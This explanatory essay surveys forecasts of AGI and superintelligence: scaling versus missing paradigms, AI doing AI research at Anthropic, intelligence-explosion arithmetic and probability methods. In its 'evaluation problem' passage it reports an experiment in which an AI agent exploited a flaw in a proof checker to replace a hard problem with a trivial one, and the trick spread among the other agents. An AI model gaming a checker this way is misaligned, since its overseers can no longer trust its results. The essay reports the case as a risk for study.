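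Much of the essay is about what developers can do when something fails. If they run out of text, they can use video, then generate artificial data. If artificial data doesn't help, they can train more efficiently on what they have, or look for a design that learns the same patterns more easily. The author accepted that language models were badly suited to long tasks, because they couldn't learn on the job and had no memory beyond their context window, but argued that methods had improved steadily for a decade by removing flaws like these, so a forecast that extended the trend already assumed that these would be removed too. The argument combines a list of known techniques with a way to search for new ones. It works as long as one of the fallbacks does, but the author gave no reason to think that they can't all fail on the same problem.

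The essay also made dated predictions that can be roughly checked. Its author was more than 80% confident that a general AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026, and one did so in 2025. The author gave less than a 20% chance that by 2026 AI would generally succeed at computer tasks that require more than an hour of planning and adapting without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take people about 12 hours. The two tests differ, since the essay allowed the AI only a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Still, the author, who expected superintelligence by 2032, seems to have underestimated how soon AI would handle long tasks. AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job, which the author's sketch left vague.

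### What the heads of the laboratories say

In January 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He didn't publish the method, so outsiders couldn't tell how complete it was. His claim was about AGI, and he described superintelligence as the next aim.

OpenAI's later plans look more like a search method. Altman expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher there, said that getting AI to do AI research was OpenAI's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. Noah Smith reproduces a post reporting this in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026).

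Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of a scaling maximalist, but he describes a loop in which models good at coding and research produce the next generation.

His company, Anthropic, is less certain than he sounds. It says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and designs can produce the judgement to choose research problems well. If they can't, it says, further progress might need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. But AI developers mostly measure abilities that already show some progress, so their measurements might not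 reveal a missing one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, and that DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas. In October 2026 he still expected AGI within two to three years. Since he can't describe the missing breakthroughs in detail, his forecast depends on confidence that researchers will find them quickly.

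By autumn 2026 leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing how to slow down. In September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. People who expected their methods to stall soon would have little reason to make these proposals.

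All of these people have money at stake. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing most in AI are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending isn't independent evidence for the forecasts. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, but a firm may spend because it fears a rival will reach superintelligence first, even if it doubts that anyone will do so soon. Anthropic spent the autumn preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says the offering could be the biggest ever. Amodei's call to slow down is a little more credible because a slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, though he also tells investors that the product is powerful by making it. Among the sceptics, Yann LeCun has a company that will do better if investors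 believe that language models are a dead end.

### What other researchers think

The best-known evidence that the route is not yet fully known is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. An AAAI panel published it in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked in universities and about a fifth in company research.

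That is a large majority, but the question covers only part of the dispute. Someone who agreed with Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" while expecting AGI within a few years. The meaning of "current AI approaches" was also changing while the panel worked, between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, as companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. It is unclear whether respondents counted that as a current approach. University researchers also had little access to the newest systems inside companies, although fewer of them had a financial reason to be optimistic.

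A newer survey, though not about scaling, shows how quickly such opinions go out of date. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. AI solved one in 2026. The AAAI result may be just as outdated, but a survey on a different question can't establish that, and a machine can solve famous problems while still lacking something that general intelligence requires.

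### Evolution or replacement

Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that the present approach won't reach AGI, though they don't cite a poll. They count better memory or learning after release as evolutions of the present paradigm, not replacements for it, and say that some of these evolutions will be necessary for AGI. Their statement can therefore be consistent with their company's expectation that AGI will arrive soon.

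They think researchers will probably look seriously for a true paradigm shift only once gradual improvement of present methods reaches its limit. The possibilities they mention are networks whose units fire in brief pulses as neurons do, analog computing, and using reinforcement learning from the start of training. Such a shift might save a great deal of data or energy, and it might also remove a limit on what present designs can compute.

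A person can agree that the current paradigm is insufficient and still expect today's systems to become AGI through gradual additions. Genewein and colleagues take that possibility seriously. Developers have already added reasoning, tools and several kinds of further training without starting over, and a very large community is working on what is still missing.

An evolution of the existing paradigm can also speed up progress considerably. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a broad index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Nothing had replaced the paradigm by the DeepMind definition, yet the trend changed about as much as one might expect from a breakthrough.

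Adding to existing models may not fix some faults, especially any that come from training on data collected in advance. Suppose a network learns from medical records that show doctors prescribing a drug only to patients who tested positive for a disease, but leave out the test results. The network learns that patients who get the drug usually have the disease. When it later prescribes the drug itself, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. More records of the same kind would not fix this, because they would also lack the test results. Genewein and colleagues list this problem among several that might require a major change, along with models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. They add that all of these problems have become less severe as models have improved, and that nobody knows whether this will continue.

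Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over scaling versus new approaches "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. They divide it into two questions, whether more compute will keep improving AI and whether those improvements lead to general intelligence. One side points out that the scaling trends have held over several orders of magnitude and says there is no principled reason for them to break at any particular size. The other side can accept those measurements but denies that a model which gets steadily better at prediction must eventually acquire, say, a sound grasp of cause and effect.

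According to one summary, people who think AGI needs only targeted innovations usually expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s, while those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. An exception is Hassabis, who thinks AGI needs new ideas but still gives an early date because he expects people to find them quickly. The timing therefore depends heavily on how effective the search for new ideas is, and AI has begun to change that.

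### AI that looks for missing ideas

The strongest case that no missing breakthrough stands in the way of superintelligence is now roughly that even if today's systems lack an important idea, they are becoming good enough at research to find it. Anthropic supports this by arguing that AI seldom advances through sudden insights. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says Claude is already good at this.

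In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its internal AI research and development Claude was doing. The aim, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, was to let the public see how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work logs, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

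In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

The steep rise is more informative than the 26% itself, because any constant bias in the grading would affect both dates. But a model was judging the contribution of models like itself, and the share of tasks Claude led doesn't measure how important those tasks were. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but people made every decision about what to try next, the company would still depend on people for new ideas.

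Anthropic has published other results that bear more closely on research ability:

| What Claude had to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small model | 3× (May 2025) | 52× (April 2026) |
| Complete open-ended coding work without correction | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Suggest a better next step than a researcher who had taken a wrong turn | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

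A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast, so Claude is far beyond human level in that test. However, the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result in minutes. The last row comes closest to testing judgement, but Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong. It shows that newer models choose better than older ones, but gives little evidence about whether they choose better than people in general.

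Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. This is a serious weakness in a search for new ideas because, as the last section explained, the most valuable ideas in AI have often been those that bring gains at large scale.

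### How much faster the search has become

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance was a large part of the reason. The public can't check much of the group's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

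Before that, people disagreed about how much AI assistance speeds up progress overall. In a survey of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was lower, and said doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the help it was then seeing. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued in reply that making staff about five times as fast should be enough to double the pace. If METR is right about the doubling, either AI assistance grew enormously in six months or Anthropic had underestimated its effect. Other causes, such as a larger supply of chips, may explain some of the gain.

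Faster research matters partly because research tends to get harder. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A field would need decades to increase its number of human researchers that much. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. But those AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, which need chips.

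### Whether a machine could make the leap

The sceptics who doubt that present systems can invent their own successors would say that no number of artificial researchers is enough. As Sarma and colleagues describe the argument, a new paradigm takes a creative leap that these systems can't reliably make. If so, automating the rest of the work would only exhaust the possible improvements sooner.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind study, hypothesizes that this is because a system trained mainly on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this "abstraction barrier" with a thought experiment in which a modern model learns from the usual amount of text, but all the scientific content predates Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since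 it would have no calculus and no concept of universal gravitation.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because people in that position didn't get to relativity by reasoning alone either. They needed more than two centuries of observations and new mathematics, so a fair test would also give the model telescopes and time. A new AI paradigm may also require much less than a new physics. The transformer rearranged operations that researchers already used, and AlexNet relied largely on methods from 1989, so a machine that could only recombine existing concepts might still have found either. This year's results in mathematics are evidence that AI can recombine ideas in useful and surprising ways, but they are much weaker evidence that it can form entirely new concepts.

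A more practical obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. An automated researcher needs a score that measures its progress, and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. A poor score misdirects the search. In one experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and organised a boycott. A search for a new learning method would be at least as vulnerable to this kind of cheating, because the method's benefits may take months to appear and an early measure that takes little compute would be easy to game.

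AI can also improve a great deal without a new paradigm. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess by learning from games against itself, with no change to its design. Language models may be starting to do something similar by producing their own training data. If this kind of self-training goes far enough, AI might reach superintelligence by refining the present method, but if progress levels off first, a breakthrough will still be needed.

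### Naam's case against an explosion

Some analysts expect runaway improvement to begin once AI can handle the whole development cycle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this hypothesis. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that current data don't support it.

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. His claim is that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Some simple arithmetic, much cruder than his own model, shows what that would mean. Suppose that each unit of progress makes AI better at research and so leads to a further k units. That brings k² units more, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

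1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The loop sustains itself only when k reaches 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak for that, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway.

He gives several reasons for expecting a weak loop. Real research is harder than the benchmarks that forecasters extrapolate, and impressive figures for AI activity correspond to much smaller gains in results. Good ideas also get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. He adds that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

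Some of that data came five weeks later. If AI assistance alone had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, k in the simple model would be at least 0.5, and the loop would need to be at most twice as strong to sustain itself. The true value of k is probably lower, because METR's estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks, and METR attributes only part of the gain to AI. Even so, the estimate is some evidence against Naam's view that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. The faster progress since 2024 that Epoch AI measured is weaker evidence, because it began before AI was doing much AI research.

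There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme scenario, in which progress becomes infinite on a particular date. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), this would require each trip round the loop to take less time than the one before, with the time shrinking rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. But if every round takes at least one month, because models need that long to train, progress never becomes infinite. It could still be faster than exponential, with each monthly round bringing a larger improvement than the last.

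Naam's conclusion also leaves open whether superintelligence depends on a missing idea. A weak self-improvement loop could still produce that idea, since a single success would be enough even without runaway growth. A strong loop that only refined the present method could progress quickly for a year and then stop. Noah Smith, who published the essay and calls himself agnostic, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

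### Telling a new paradigm from a better old one

Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI has found a new paradigm, since reasoning models changed the trend without replacing earlier methods. A shift could also leave some measures unchanged. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A laboratory that tracked only pretraining loss would have missed much of what made models better after 2024.

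Sarma and colleagues would look at what happens when single training runs cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so the informative tasks are those unlike anything in training, especially ones that require reasoning about causes or take a long time. If performance on those tasks stays poor despite far more compute, present designs are probably missing something. Such a test is hard to build, because a model's training data may cover almost everything written and so include something similar to any task people can think of.

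If people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and AI found a more efficient way to reach the same score, it only improved an existing method. The evidence for a new paradigm would be stronger if an AI system chose the problem itself and its solution removed a known shortcoming, for instance by letting a model learn a job from a few examples. The method would also have to work in the largest models, where the agents in Anthropic's safety experiment had difficulty.

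A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017, give a group of its agents the computers and translation problems of that time, and see whether they invent something like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs is much smaller at low compute, so the agents would have to test their ideas in fairly large training runs. If they failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on less text might just be worse at research. But if they succeeded, it would be hard to argue that people have to find the next architecture themselves.

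## How forecasters put a probability on a missing piece

Until somebody runs a test like that, forecasters can only estimate the chance that people or machines will find an idea nobody can yet describe. Genewein and colleagues mostly decline to try, and recommend quantitative models only for progress from scaling. But a date that comes purely from extending trends assumes that nothing is missing. Forecasters who have addressed the missing piece have used several methods, and their probabilities for roughly human-level AI range from less than 0.1% by 2032 to about 50% by the end of 2027, partly because they define the target differently.

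### Multiplying the necessary steps

A forecaster can list every step an outcome requires, estimate the chance of each and multiply the estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, with enough machines already in place to do it. They estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

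| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
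| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Only the first two rows are mainly about missing ideas, and together they come to 24%. The other eight reduce that to 0.4%, mostly because the AI might be too expensive, too scarce or too late. An expensive superhuman AI would not have met their definition. Someone could therefore accept all ten numbers and still give nearly one chance in four that researchers will have the necessary algorithms by 2043. (The cost row may hide a gate of its own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient in 15 years, partly because nobody had a real successor to the transistor.)

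Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%, and the steps have to average more than 93% to reach 50%. The low result is justified if all ten steps are necessary and the numbers are right. But it is too low if the forecaster forgets that success at one step makes the others more likely, or overlooks other ways of reaching the goal.

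Suppose a route has three gates, each with a 60% chance of opening by some date. If the gates are independent, the chance that the whole route opens is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

Now suppose there are four independent routes of this kind. All four fail with probability 0.784⁴, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%, even though each gate is as hard to open as before. The first calculation covers the "max" within one route in the formula for T at the start, but omits the "min" across routes.

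Real gates and routes are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes very good at research. If it does, each gate has a 90% chance of opening, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance, so the average is still 60%. The chance that a single route succeeds rises to 38%, because its gates tend to open together. But the chance that at least one of four routes succeeds falls to 55%, because the routes also tend to fail together.

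Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both complaints. They said they had kept the steps generic, so that "algorithms" covers any algorithm that works, and had adjusted the later steps to fit a world on its way to AGI. For example, they raised their estimates of chip production and the risk of war. The first reply works for the algorithms row, since every route needs some algorithm. The second depends on how accurately they pictured a world with AGI, and they doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much.

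### How the steps have fared since 2023

The cost estimate now looks much too pessimistic, at least for one kind of expert work. It assumed that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Binder's estimate, given earlier, averages 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per open mathematical problem solved. If the brain is as powerful as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought, the machines solved each problem with about as much calculation as a brain does in a quarter of a second. Each solution cost about $110, while four months of human work at $25 an hour would cost about $17,000.

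They allowed for AI needing far less compute than the brain, and mathematics is only one field. But the same unknown, how much compute a mind needs, also affects the estimate for chips and power. They say manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A forecaster who revises the first estimate should therefore also revise the one for chips and power.

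The record on learning is mixed. Reinforcement learning has worked very well on problems that a computer can check, which fits the sort of new technique Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said rapid learning would require. But models still don't learn a job from a handful of examples, and the mathematical results aren't evidence about robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected governments to intervene as AI improved, and AI's progress itself to prompt calls for delay. Leading developers have since called for a slowdown, so these estimates look more reasonable than they may have in 2023.

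If each of the five technical steps had a 90% probability, the product would rise from 0.4% to 22%. The probabilities for the five derailment steps multiply to 38%, so the total could not exceed that even if every technical step were certain. The paper's low estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that a breakthrough is missing, because a war can delay a technology even when every technical step succeeds.

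### Waiting for the next breakthrough

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that large language models can never become AGI. He then asks how long people would have to wait for something that can, without listing the steps it would take. His list of landmarks includes neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason before answering in 2024.

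He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has. A companion post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, explains it with geysers. If a sign says a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, a visitor who knows nothing else should expect another eruption soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the visitor to arrive within an hour of the next eruption.

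The rule follows from one assumption. Let L be the whole gap between two breakthroughs and T the part that has already passed. If the present is a random moment in the gap, the fraction T/L is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next breakthrough comes within t years if L is no greater than T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

P(next within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

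For the first geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86%. For the second, it is about one in a billion. For AI, the answer depends on how large an advance the sceptic thinks is necessary:

| Last advance of the required size | Years since (T) | 25% chance within | 50% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
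| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Alexander uses the two middle rows. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with language models, so the missing advance should be about as big as the transformer or, at most, deep learning. That gives a 25% chance of the advance within three to five years, which is roughly when people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will arrive. The need for a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to stop worrying about the next few years.

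The same formula also gives a 10% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 81 years, and the average wait it implies is infinite. A sceptic could cite these results with as much justification as Alexander cites the 25%.

### Testing the rule

On Alexander's list, deep learning arrived in 2010, 43 years after multi-layer networks. In 1976, nine years into the gap, the rule would have given even odds of a successor by 1985, 25 years too early. In 2000, 33 years in, it would have given even odds by 2033, 23 years too late.

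The rule's median date is too early during the first half of any gap and too late during the second half. Averaged over a completed gap, its 50% forecasts come true half of the time and its 25% forecasts a quarter of the time, however long the gap was. The same would be true of the intervals between buses, so a good score on the history of AI is no evidence that the rule suits AI. Whether the rule is useful now depends on whether 2026 is a typical moment in the gap, and somebody who knows how much money and talent are going into the search has reasons to think it isn't.

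Alexander treats the rule as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model, and he admits he isn't sure what its statistical assumption means for AI. He also thinks the rule overestimates the wait. Good ideas may get harder to find, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. In AI the number of researchers has grown unusually fast, and machines are starting to do some of the research.

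Another simple assumption is that advances come at a constant average rate. If there have been four as large as the transformer in about 70 years, that assumption puts the chance of another within three years at 16%, instead of 25%, and the chance within five years at about 25%.

Deciding which events to count is harder. Alexander's list omits backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. Adding it splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. His landmarks are also the ones that led to today's chatbots, and people recognised the importance of some of them only later. In 2017, for example, the transformer looked like a better way to translate text. If the next paradigm is already in some neglected paper, somebody only has to notice it and scale it up.

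The next new paradigm may also not be the one AGI needs. If there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years and an even chance that it supplies the missing piece, the chance of getting the missing piece in that time is 12.5%, or slightly more if a second paradigm could also arrive. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs several advances in sequence will give a lower probability.

### Where a new paradigm would start

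Alexander expects a new method to take over roughly where language models stop improving and to continue at the same pace. If progress stalls, he thinks companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and one of them will work. Even the right idea might need years of development. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. If he is right, extending the present trend is the best forecast even for people who think language models will fail.

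The aircraft speed records in his companion post illustrate the idea. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until they approached their limit, then switched to jets, and the record kept rising. But the pattern ended after ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h, and that record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

Two of the earlier cases fit less well. Ceramic superconductors started where the older materials had stalled, but then improved about 14 times as fast. Aeroplanes took 16 years to overtake steamships on the Atlantic.

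Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected that continual learning would be more like the aeroplane. One, drawing on Steven Byrnes, argued that developers can't convert a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning, and would have to train it that way from the start. If so, the new system would not inherit the old one's abilities. Another reader thought that the missing piece is a suitable design, and that companies have little commercial reason to build it while they replace their models every few months. A third pointed out that a continual learner might be useless at first, because nobody will use a system that needs 500 demonstrations of a task that a person learns in five.

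Alexander's two arguments are also in some tension. He treats the nine years since the transformer as a measure of how long such advances take, but he also says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If companies have hardly been looking, those nine years are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take. It might be much shorter because the whole field would join in, or researchers might only then discover how hard the problem is.

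### Starting from ignorance

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, from 2021, are similar to the waiting-time rule but more cautious. He deliberately ignored how capable AI already was and asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how hard such goals usually are, and how much effort had gone in. He treated each unit of past effort as a failed trial, and each failure slightly lowers the probability that the next trial will succeed.

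In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year and the first is in 1956, when AI began as a field. Suppose someone thought at the start that a year's work had one chance in 300 of succeeding. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and the chance of success in the following 16 years was about

16/(300 + 64 + 16) = 4%

Without the 300, this is Alexander's rule, which would give 16/80, or 20%. Adding 300 treats a young field as if it had already failed for 300 more years, so it doesn't look close to success merely because it is young.

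Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power as trials. Both had been growing quickly, so each coming year would contain more trials, which raised the probabilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* gives his central estimate as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming it had not arrived already. This is a sensible starting point for a missing idea that nobody can describe, but it is inadequate on its own in 2026 because its main strength was leaving out the evidence that has changed most.

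### Weighing two cases

A forecaster who is unsure whether anything is missing can give each possibility a weight. If p is the chance that the present paradigm is enough, then

P(by a date) = p × P(by then, if it is enough) + (1 − p) × P(by then, if it isn't)

To take invented numbers, suppose p is 60% and, if the present paradigm is enough, superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. If it isn't enough, somebody has to find a new paradigm within about four years, to leave two for development. The waiting-time rule gives that a 31% chance, and an even chance that it is the right one leaves 15%. The total is

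0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48

Marcus answers "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, and someone who agrees might set p at 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, the total is 26%. A big disagreement about whether something is missing therefore changes the forecast by less than a factor of two, provided both sides accept the 15%. If 2032 passes without superintelligence, the first forecaster should lower p from 60% to about 35%.

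*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* leans towards the second possibility without excluding the first. It predicts that companies will organize huge numbers of AI agents into something like a research industry, which will run into trouble well before it takes off. But it also allows that improving the current paradigm may not require real innovation, in which case the agents might succeed.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

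The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress through a series of milestones. An automated coder can replace a company's whole programming staff. A superhuman AI researcher can do that and also match the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments. Superintelligence outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between those humans and the median professional. The model extends trends in computing and coding ability and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

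The model has no separate term for a missing paradigm. The forecasters allow for one, and for everything else the model omits, when they adjust its output by judgement. Kokotajlo has been unimpressed by most claims about the limits of deep learning, because researchers have overcome one supposed limit after another. He found two limits especially plausible, continual learning and data efficiency, and said he wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance to human level. But he doubted that AI research needs either. He thought a company could collect lessons from all its working agents and update the model regularly, and that the missing paradigms would soon follow once AI sped up research. In December 2025 he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

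The group's forecasts for the automated coder in August 2026 show where its members disagree. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

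The three forecasts' earliest dates are within five months of one another, but their latest dates are 40 years apart. All three assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation can't explain the difference. Any probability that a forecaster gives to a missing piece has to fall on the later dates, but late dates can have other causes too. Eli Lifland had earlier lengthened his forecast mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

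One of the group's simpler calculations shows how the central dates arise. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as productive, that the gain (the productivity multiplier minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Assuming nothing interrupts the doublings, the gain takes about 4.2 of them, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028.

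In November the group revised its dates, mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

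This is a large revision based on a single report, and much of that report's evidence isn't public. Earlier revisions had moved the dates in both directions. In December 2025, improvements to the model pushed its dates three to five years later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but such swings suggest that even wide ranges of dates can understate the uncertainty.

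Other responses to METR's report varied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many people remain sceptical.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers some support for the general approach. This second model uses fewer assumptions and still reaches near-complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s. The two models are only partly independent, since both extend similar trends in compute and efficiency. METR names two main uncertainties: how to measure progress in algorithms, and how effective compute relates to the share of real work that AI can automate. A missing idea would affect the second. If automation levelled off at 95% because the remaining tasks needed something new, both models would be wrong for the same reason, since more effective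 compute would no longer increase automation.

### Less than one chance in a thousand

An essay published online in 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, and its author was more than 95% confident in that number. Under the essay's demanding definition, AGI had to learn from as few examples as people do and match their reliability, originality and ability to cope with new situations.

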